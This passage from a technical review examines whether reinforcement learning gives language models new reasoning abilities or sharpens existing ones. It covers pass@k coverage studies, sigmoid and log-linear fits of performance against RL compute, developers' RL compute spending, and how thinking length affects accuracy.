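By making each step more reliable, reinforcement learning could make a problem solvable even if the model never trained on it. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a five-step solution with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, which is about 69 times as high.

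Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four made-up systems of calculation, based on structures such as the moves of a Rubik's cube. The rules were unfamiliar, so models could not have memorised answers in pretraining. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 training steps on single-step calculations only, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five steps.

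Training moved some of the longer problems from practically unsolvable to reliably solvable. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, including some single-step ones.

This is good evidence for how reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach, and it fits the experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue with models trained from scratch. It is less clear whether the longer solutions count as new. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the model's chance of solving it is below about 2.3% per try, a threshold they derive from a test with no successes in 128 tries. But a model with only a 0.24% chance per try would still have a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 tries, and a 92% chance in 1,024. The same improvement could therefore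 look like a new ability in a test with 128 tries and like sharpening in one with 1,024.

### Coverage and strategies in two model families

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that coverage rose in some cases and fell in others under the same training recipe. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 512 questions per step.

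They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test question. These are the resulting pass@1,024 scores:

| Test | Qwen, base | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma, before | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
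| GPQA Diamond (science) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Single-try accuracy rose in all nine mathematics comparisons, but coverage fell in seven of them. The GPQA results mean very little because the questions are multiple-choice, and guessing alone can find the right option in 1,024 tries.

The AIME results are also fragile, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. When they trained Qwen on mathematics alone, its coverage changed on only four questions. On the 2024 contest, the base model solved one question three times in 1,024 tries and another once, while the trained model never solved either. On the 2025 contest, the trained model solved two questions that the base model had always missed, one of them 24 times and the other once. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

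BoxNet is much better evidence that coverage can grow. The model has to plan moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets, which is almost impossible by guessing. Training Qwen on mathematics alone raised its single-try accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9%, along with the 17-point rise in coverage. Gemma solved 14 more of the 100 problems but became less reliable on those it could already solve, so its single-try accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one problem with three boxes, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 tries to 749, a change far too large to be sampling luck.

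Training can also destroy an ability that the base model shows fairly often. One CodeContests problem requires adding up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 tries, and one of its correct programs was efficient because it sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and code, the model never solved the problem, and every program it wrote was too slow.

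To see what training had changed, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped matching strategies, and a second model checked the labels. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training.

Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. One programming problem was to find where one text pattern occurs near another. All 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 programs used a faster binary search.

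The base model may still be able to use those strategies. If it uses a strategy in 5% of its responses, a set of 16 will miss it 44% of the time. A second set of 16 base-model responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% has to be compared with that share to tell how much of it is due to training.

### A theory of strategy selection

Cheng and colleagues account for the gains and the losses by treating a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. If z is the strategy and y the answer to question x, then π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z). Training makes a strategy more likely on the questions where it earns rewards, and this preference carries over to a new question x′:

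π_t(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [π_t(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

Here π₀ is the base model, π_t is the model after training for time t, and the xᵢ are the training questions. The exponent c measures how much the model's internal representation of x′ overlaps with that of each training question. In the long run, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from training, in the same proportions to one another as before training.

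Suppose a base model tries to solve a question by listing cases 89.9% of the time, by algebra 10% of the time and by a symmetry argument 0.1% of the time. Only the symmetry argument works, and the model always carries it out correctly. If training leaves only algebra and symmetry, in the same proportion to each other, the share for symmetry rises to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The chance of solving the question within 256 tries then rises from 23% to 92%. If training instead leaves only listing and algebra, that chance falls to zero.

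In this example, coverage widens although the model never gains a strategy, so wider coverage alone does not prove that reinforcement learning has created one. The theory also can't show that reinforcement learning creates no new strategies, because it assumes a fixed library of strategies from the start. It does explain why single-try accuracy is a poor guide to coverage at N tries, which depends mostly on questions that the model solves about once in N tries. Cheng and colleagues also apply the theory to compute and to transfer between subjects.

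### How many tries should count

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on that problem, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,024 failures, the limit is 0.29%. No practical number of samples can distinguish a solution the model can't produce from one it produces once in 100,000 tries.

Drawing more samples would not settle whether training adds new abilities, because a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, but they reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is well within practical limits. That is a fair defence of their finding, but the conclusion then depends on the number of tries allowed, so any claim that a base model can solve a problem has to state that number.

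Dragoi and colleagues suggest setting a required level of reliability instead of a number of tries. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its tries. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. As the number of tries, k, grows, nearly all the weight falls on values of τ close to zero.

On five sets of mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, GRPO raised Cover@0.2 from 14.9% to 22.7% and Cover@0.8 from 1.1% to 12.0%. These figures are a much better measure of what a user would notice than coverage at 1,024 tries. They don't settle whether training adds new abilities, since both sides agree that it makes models more reliable.

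The hardest case is a solution that the base model produces once in a million tries and the trained model produces half the time. A 95% chance of getting it from the base model would require about three million samples and a way to recognise the correct one. In practice, the trained model has a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution in principle.

Reinforcement learning could hardly make a one-in-a-million solution reliable by rewarding that solution directly. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training, so if every question had been this hard, roughly five would have been correct. Such a solution can become reliable only if the model learns something from other problems that also helps with this one, such as how to carry out a step more reliably or choose a better strategy. That is closer to what people usually mean by learning than to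 finding an answer the model already had.

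## How performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute

Most of the training runs described so far ended after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, too soon to show whether the gains were about to level off. OpenAI's chart for o1 covered a hundredfold range of training compute but had no units. A better test is to continue one run for much longer than usual, fit a curve to the early results, and see whether it predicts the later ones.

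### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to run this test in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In the longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. R1-Zero took about as many GPU-hours, but it was a far larger model trained on much slower chips. They fitted a curve to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed close to the prediction.

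The curve is a sigmoid, which has the shape of a stretched S when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the model's accuracy after an amount C of training compute, and R₀ is its accuracy at the start. A is the ceiling, which accuracy approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steeply accuracy rises.

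Suppose a model's accuracy starts at 0.20, its ceiling is 0.61 and B is 1. Accuracy is 0.405 at the midpoint, 0.573 with ten times as much compute and 0.606 with a hundred times as much. The first tenfold increase adds about 17 percentage points and the second adds about 3. If B were 1.92, as Khatri and colleagues found for their standard settings, accuracy would already be 0.605 after the first tenfold increase.

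The forecast is less impressive than the length of the run suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run added at most 3 points. For comparison, repeated runs with the standard settings gave ceilings that differed by up to about 2 points.

A second run is a better test. Khatri and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours. They then predicted the model's accuracy up to 45,000 hours, and the prediction again held. Over that range, the curve climbs from 90% to 98% of the total gain.

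They also had a good reason to prefer a sigmoid to the power law that researchers normally use for pretraining. A power law fitted to the 8-billion-parameter run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the implied ceiling to 0.74, whereas the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 from either starting point.

### Ceiling and speed

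The sigmoid distinguishes recipe changes that raise the performance ceiling from those that help a model reach the same ceiling sooner. The two are easy to confuse in a short experiment.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects on the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers to compute the model's final layer in both the program that generates responses and the one that computes updates. This reduced the mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities, the kind of mismatch that had made training collapse in *Ring-Zero*, and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

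Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by replacing *DAPO*'s clipping rule with CISPO, which caps the weight of a token that has passed the limit but, unlike clipping, still uses it for training. With *DAPO*'s rule, even changing the upper limit changed the ceiling.

Other choices mostly affected speed. It made little difference whether the algorithm divided advantages by their standard deviation, the step that Dr. GRPO removes. It also mattered little whether a fixed-size batch contained many questions with a few responses each or fewer questions with more responses. Letting the two programs run continuously, without waiting for each other, made training much more efficient. Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this also raises the ceiling. They describe the ceilings as similar in the main text, but in an appendix they count this among the few choices that move them.

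They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. The ceilings stayed within about 2 points of one another, even when the reversed choice was the extra precision or CISPO. The 9-point gain from precision was therefore specific to a recipe that was sensitive to the mismatch, although precision still helped in a similar test on Scout.

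Longer responses, larger batches and a larger model raised the ceiling of the full recipe:

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 8B model, responses up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 8B model, larger batches (the 100,000-hour run) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

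The first two rows show how a short experiment can mislead. If both runs start at 0.20, the fitted curves put the standard run at 0.58 after 10,000 hours and the run with longer responses at 0.40. The run with longer responses catches up only at about 40,000 hours. A group limited to 10,000 hours would probably choose the standard recipe, even though it does worse in longer runs.

ScaleRL also beat versions of several published recipes, including a version of DeepSeek's that became unstable after about 6,000 hours. That version used a clipping limit of 0.2, whereas DeepSeek used 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, so the comparison is evidence against plain GRPO with common settings but not against the recipe DeepSeek ran.

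### What the ceiling applies to

Before reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a curated set of reasoning examples, for about 32 billion tokens in total, so none of these runs was zero RL. The curves therefore show what reinforcement learning adds after substantial supervised training. A base model without that training might have a different ceiling, a later midpoint or both.

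The fixed set of problems is a more serious limit. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 mathematics problems, kept 1,000 of them for testing and trained on the rest repeatedly. At 2,048 responses per step and 16 per question, the longest run, of 7,400 steps, would have drawn about 950,000 questions, or roughly 18 passes through the training set. Hard questions came up more often, because they permanently dropped any question that the model got right at least 90% of the time.

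GRPO-style algorithms can learn only from questions that the model gets right some of the time, and a model trained on a fixed set of problems runs out of these as training goes on. The curve would then flatten even if reinforcement learning could have taken the model further on new problems. Khatri and colleagues therefore state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data. The ceiling of 0.645 applies to this model, recipe and problem set, and a developer who keeps adding suitable problems may exceed it.

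Repeating problems probably did little harm by itself. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept total training fixed and varied how often each problem was repeated. Using each problem 25 times worked about as well as using more problems fewer times, but at 100 repetitions the model began to overfit. Their experiment doesn't show how much new problems would help a model that has stopped improving on the old ones, which is what matters for the ceiling.

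The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In the long training run, accuracy on the AIME rose along with accuracy on these test problems, so the model did not merely adapt to one collection. But with smaller batches, results on outside tests stopped improving while accuracy on the collection's test problems kept rising.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

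Much of the 2026 work uses a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the accuracy at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's charts show this relationship. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the sigmoid by replacing the curve with a tangent line. The paper uses this approximation because most of its runs stopped long before the plateau, and a run that never flattens gives almost no information about how high the plateau is.

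For the earlier example, with a start of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.61 and a B of 1, the line that touches the curve at its midpoint rises by (A − R₀) × B × ln 10 / 4, or 0.236, for every tenfold increase. The two laws then predict:

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.573 | 0.641 |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.877 |
| 1,000 | 0.610 | 1.113 |

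No realistic experiment could distinguish the two fits at twice the compute. They differ by 27 points at a hundred times the compute, and at a thousand times the straight line predicts an accuracy above 100%. A good fit to a straight line is therefore no evidence that the gains will continue.

Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on the two Qwen models from their coverage experiments. They fitted each law to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the cumulative compute. Both laws predicted the later mathematics scores well, but programming and planning scores were more erratic and harder to forecast.

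Performance stayed closer to the straight line for the model trained only on mathematics, while it began to level off for the model trained on mathematics and code, where the sigmoid fit better. Unlike Khatri and colleagues, they measured accuracy on established tests outside the training data, which is closer to what a developer wants to predict. There is therefore decent evidence that performance can be forecast for a doubling of compute, but little for a tenfold increase.

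*Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) shows that a commercial model's pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The model also improved on problems it had not trained on. Meta doesn't report the amount of compute, and steps are a poor substitute because the compute per step depends on the length of the responses. Meta also takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model has not lost variety, but 16 tries may be too few to tell, since the base models tested by Yue and colleagues often needed more than that to overtake the trained ones.

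Cheng and colleagues list Tan and colleagues among the users of the straight-line law, but their formula is different. It relates the logarithm of the error rate L, which is 1 minus accuracy, to the logarithm of compute:

log L = −k × log C + E

Here E is a constant, and k determines how fast the error rate falls as compute grows. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 10⁻ᵏ. If k is 0.1 and accuracy starts at 40%, three tenfold increases raise it to 52%, 62% and 70%. The gains shrink, as they do near the top of a sigmoid, but accuracy has no ceiling below 100%.

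Tan and colleagues report an excellent fit for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and for Llama models. All three formulas fit well over the ranges researchers have tested, so the choice between them matters mainly for extrapolation, where there is the least evidence. Khatri and colleagues' long training run favours a curve with a ceiling below 100%, at least when the problem set is fixed.

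### Whether a better base model gains more

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the same reinforcement learning does more for a larger base model, by training seven sizes of Qwen2.5 with one recipe. Larger models removed a bigger fraction of their errors for each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters, which they describe with the formula

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

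where N is the number of parameters, K_max is the limit that k approaches, and N₀ is the size at which k reaches half that limit. At a small budget, the 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion one, because each of its steps cost less and it could take more of them.

The benefit was mostly confined to mathematics. Programming and science scores rose only slightly, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

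Shen and colleagues varied the pretraining, which outsiders can't do with Qwen. They chose chess because small models can play it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, on models with 20 to 680 million parameters.

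Models that were better at predicting human moves after pretraining reached higher accuracy for a given amount of reinforcement learning. At the largest amount, the rank correlation between prediction quality and accuracy was 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, which widened their initial advantage. The slope b had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

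The chess experiment is the controlled test that the early comparisons on GSM8K lacked, though in a very narrow domain. Shen and colleagues repeated it with a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical pretraining, and found the same two patterns. Their chess runs were limited in scale, using at most about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for reinforcement learning, probably thousands of times fewer than R1-Zero used.

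The researchers also studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning does little for a weak model. As the budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning rises, from 5% to 32% of the total for the smallest model. These results are for single-answer accuracy. For solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, additional pretraining was often more effective than additional reinforcement learning.

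### How much the leading developers spend

Khatri and colleagues calculate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Their figure is higher than the earlier 3.6% because they divide by the 2.664 million GPU-hours that *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pretraining alone.

R1-Zero's share of actual computation was probably lower. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. If the true values are near the middle of those ranges, its share was closer to 2%.

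Other developers have disclosed much less:

| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from published settings |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| R1-Zero | 3.75% of GPU-hours | DeepSeek's figures |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of the cost, for all training after pretraining (post-training) | DeepSeek's statement |
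| Grok 4 (xAI) | About equal | A chart in xAI's launch video |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | More than pretraining | A second-hand report of Cursor's statement |

The two smallest shares belong to models that were first trained on reasoning produced by stronger models. These models show that a high test score is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a developer used.

OpenAI has disclosed only the relative growth in its training compute. A chart from the launch of o3 in April 2025 shows that o3 used about ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI argues that the chart must refer to reinforcement learning alone, because the earliest version of o1 on it scores about 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model trained with that little compute in total would be very unlikely to score so high. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that o1,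 o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model. If so, the improvement from o1 to o3 did not come from a better base model. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the analysts could be wrong.

xAI made a similar jump. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in reinforcement learning from Grok 3 to Grok 4 at about tenfold as well, and in July 2025 xAI's chart showed it roughly level with pretraining.

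DeepSeek scaled up reinforcement learning more slowly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, though that budget covers more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek considers the model comparable to GPT-5 at reasoning, but says it has less world knowledge than Google's Gemini 3 Pro because it was trained with less total compute. This gap illustrates that reinforcement learning on checkable problems does not replace everything that pretraining provides.

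The clearest claim that reinforcement learning has used more compute than pretraining concerns Cursor's programming model Composer 1.5. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model, using more compute than had gone into pretraining that base. The article is a weak source because it comes from a marketing agency. The comparison also depends on the size of the base model, since a company that starts from a modest one can exceed its pretraining compute with far less compute than OpenAI would need.

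Meta also announced in August that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks", though it gives no figures. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the announcement in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*.

### Ord's argument that the gains are expensive

Ord used OpenAI's two o1 charts to estimate how much reinforcement-learning compute improves performance. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for thinking raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore raised accuracy by roughly half as much, so he concludes that going from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times as much compute, rather than 100 times.

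The o3 chart shows a similar result, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Ten-thousandfold is a round figure. His readings imply an increase of about 4,000 times on the o1 chart and about 7,000 times on the o3 chart, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

Ord looked for the same relationship between models. At equal accuracy, o3 uses about a third as many tokens as o1, as one would expect if ten times as much reinforcement learning improves accuracy as much as three times as much thinking. He finds the same gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this adds little support, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, and Ord infers a further tenfold increase partly from the pattern he is trying to confirm.

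The poor returns on reinforcement-learning compute did not matter at first because so little was being used. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, or by a factor of 5.5. In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before scaling up reinforcement learning stopped being cheap.

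Ord's most dramatic estimate is that reinforcement-learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce a gain as large as that from one numbered GPT model to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each of those steps used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord uses earlier studies to equate this with about 1,000 times more thinking. He then converts thinking into reinforcement learning by doubling the number of tenfold increases from three to six. One of the earlier studies concerned board games, and a small error in either conversion would change the answer by a factor of ten or more. The estimate is much weaker than the argument about costs, which needs only arithmetic.

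The main reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that more thinking is often a cheaper way to solve a given problem than more training. But it doubts the 10,000 figure, because Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose details nobody outside OpenAI knows. It adds that a better algorithm can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's line is more than twice as steep as GRPO's.

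This is a strong objection, because the slope determines how many tenfold increases in compute a given gain requires. If performance rose twice as steeply with OpenAI's current recipe as with the one behind the o1 chart, the gain that Ord estimated would need 10,000 times the compute would need about 100 times. But the ScaleRL comparison comes from much smaller runs, and the same study shows the steep line bending towards a ceiling. A better recipe can therefore produce more improvement from each tenfold increase, but the improvement would still eventually level off.

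Ord was also concerned that models would have to generate longer chains of thought to realise the gains, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the price of any fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, in April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the total cost. This trend suggests that a given task will not stay expensive, but the hardest tasks at any moment still will be.

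### Epoch AI's forecast and what followed

In May 2025, before Grok 4, Epoch AI forecast that reinforcement-learning compute would catch up with that of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year" if developers kept increasing it tenfold every few months, as OpenAI had from o1 to o3. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow.

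The forecast relied on rough guesses about the starting point. Epoch AI put R1's reinforcement learning at about 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. DeepSeek's later figures imply about 5%, even counting R1-Zero and the creation of R1's fine-tuning data. At tenfold growth every few months, an error of that size shifts the forecast date by only two or three months.

The first half of the forecast has been fairly accurate. Two months later, based on xAI's chart, Grok 4 already appeared to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and Cursor appears to have passed that point by May 2026. DeepSeek was well short of it at the end of 2025. Ord thought then that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not reached it, and none of the three has published the share of compute it uses for reinforcement learning, which would confirm or refute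 this.

People outside the companies can't check whether growth slowed after the catch-up, because they would need two comparable figures from the same developer for that period. Reasoning models have clearly kept improving fast through 2026. This is evidence against the prediction that progress would stall once reinforcement learning became expensive, but it isn't a clean test of either argument, because developers improved other things at the same time. For example, Meta reports that its new pretraining recipe reaches the same ability as its previous one with less than a tenth of the compute, and SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI has fixed problems that had held back its pretraining.

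In its original forecast, Epoch AI said that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast even after compute growth slowed. It also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems first. Khatri and colleagues found that performance plateaued on a fixed problem set, which makes that warning more credible and suggests that part of the next tenfold increase in spending will have to go to new problems rather than more passes through the old ones.

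## How performance changes with thinking time

OpenAI also claimed that o1 does better when it thinks for longer about a question. Testing this requires some control over how much a model writes, which is harder to get than it sounds. The interpretation of several well-known results depends on why some answers were longer than others.

### Three ways to spend test-time compute

A model can write one longer chain of thought, or answer the same question many times independently and take a vote. It can also search, with a scorer choosing which unfinished solutions to continue.

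Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Voting doesn't change each attempt's chance of success, and if one particular wrong answer turns up 15% of the time, adding more votes makes that answer more likely to beat the correct one.

Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps and gets each step right 80% of the time. It then gets all ten right in about 11% of attempts. If it corrects half of its mistakes as it goes, each step becomes 90% reliable and the success rate rises to about 35%. This works only if the model can detect its mistakes. A model that replaces correct steps with wrong ones will do worse the longer it writes. Search is similarly limited by the accuracy of its scorer.

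On some problems, many short attempts cannot replace one long one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) showed that when a model has to work out which points in a network are connected, one long chain of thought can do as well as exponentially many short ones. The intuition is that a chain too short to trace the path is little better than a guess, and a vote over guesses does not trace the path either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found something similar on tasks that require many steps in a row. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, voting helped slightly but did not come close to a chain of thought that used the same number of tokens.

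### DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-4o

DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, although 16 answers together take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. On the 2024 AIME, voting over 64 answers added only about 4 points to GPT-4o's score.

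DeepSeek concludes that independent samples can't replace a chain in which later steps build on earlier ones. But GPT-4o and R1 differ in base model and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of thinking time. V3, which has the same base as R1 but does not reason at length, scored 39.2% on the AIME. This is about 30 points above GPT-4o, which also answers without long reasoning, while the full gap between GPT-4o and R1 is about 70 points.

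DeepSeek's other AIME scores suggest that voting is not weak in general. The Qwen models here are the ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1:

| Model | One answer | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B, imitating R1 | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 7B, imitating R1 | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 32B, imitating R1 | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

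Voting added 28 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4 for GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o's correct answers were too rare to win the vote on many problems, while the small model's correct answers usually outnumbered any single wrong one. R1 solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once in 64 tries, and voting got 26 of them right, so even a perfect choice among its answers would have added only one more. Long chains and voting work well together, but combining them requires generating 64 long chains per question.

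### Why long answers are often wrong

R1 used fewer than 100 thinking tokens on questions like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 on the easier competition problems, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Because it thinks longer about harder problems, a plot of accuracy against length can make longer thinking look harmful even when it helps. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 90% right, and 18,000 on hard ones and gets 30% right. Its longer answers are less accurate, but limiting it to 5,000 tokens on the hard problems might reduce its accuracy on them to 5%.

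Comparing answers to the same problem removes this difficulty, but an attempt that starts badly also tends to run long because the model keeps backtracking. The extra length is then a result of the trouble rather than its cause.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from their model until every AIME question had one below a certain length, then repeated this with higher limits. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. On one question they examined, the short answer took the right approach from the start, while the longer one backtracked a lot. Lambert had suggested that OpenAI might have made its o1 test-time chart by grouping answers by length, but for this model a similar procedure produces a curve that falls instead of rising.

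The same problem affects the best-known finding about R1's thinking time. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 chains of thought from R1 for each of the 30 AIME problems and sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. The pattern also held for the contest as a whole, and it appeared again when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12.

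Marjanović and colleagues call the peak a "sweet spot" and suggest two reasons for the fall. R1 may follow a wrong approach until it gives up, or it may find the right answer and then wrongly reject it. Only in the second case would extra thinking do harm. Because R1 itself determined the lengths, the experiment can't show how often each happens. The researchers correctly warn that their results are not evidence against test-time scaling.

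### Forcing a model to stop or continue

A better experiment controls the length of the reasoning directly. Muennighoff and colleagues did this by editing the model's output as the model generated it. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, so that the model had to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, they replaced that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model produced it. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the inserted "Wait", it reread the question and found the third.

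The model s1-32B was made by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily as researchers allowed it more tokens, reaching 50% when it stopped by itself and 57% when they forced it to continue.

The first part of that curve is much better evidence than the last, where the rise from 50% to 57% means solving two more problems out of 30. Forcing the model to continue twice gained one problem when "Wait" was added, and none when "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing was added. The gains levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

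A model can get more accurate with more thinking time after imitating a small number of long reasoning chains, as s1-32B did without reinforcement learning. A rising test-time curve is therefore no evidence that a model's developer used reinforcement learning.

Asking the model for a given length worked badly. It could not count its own tokens, and when told to use fewer steps, it made each step longer.

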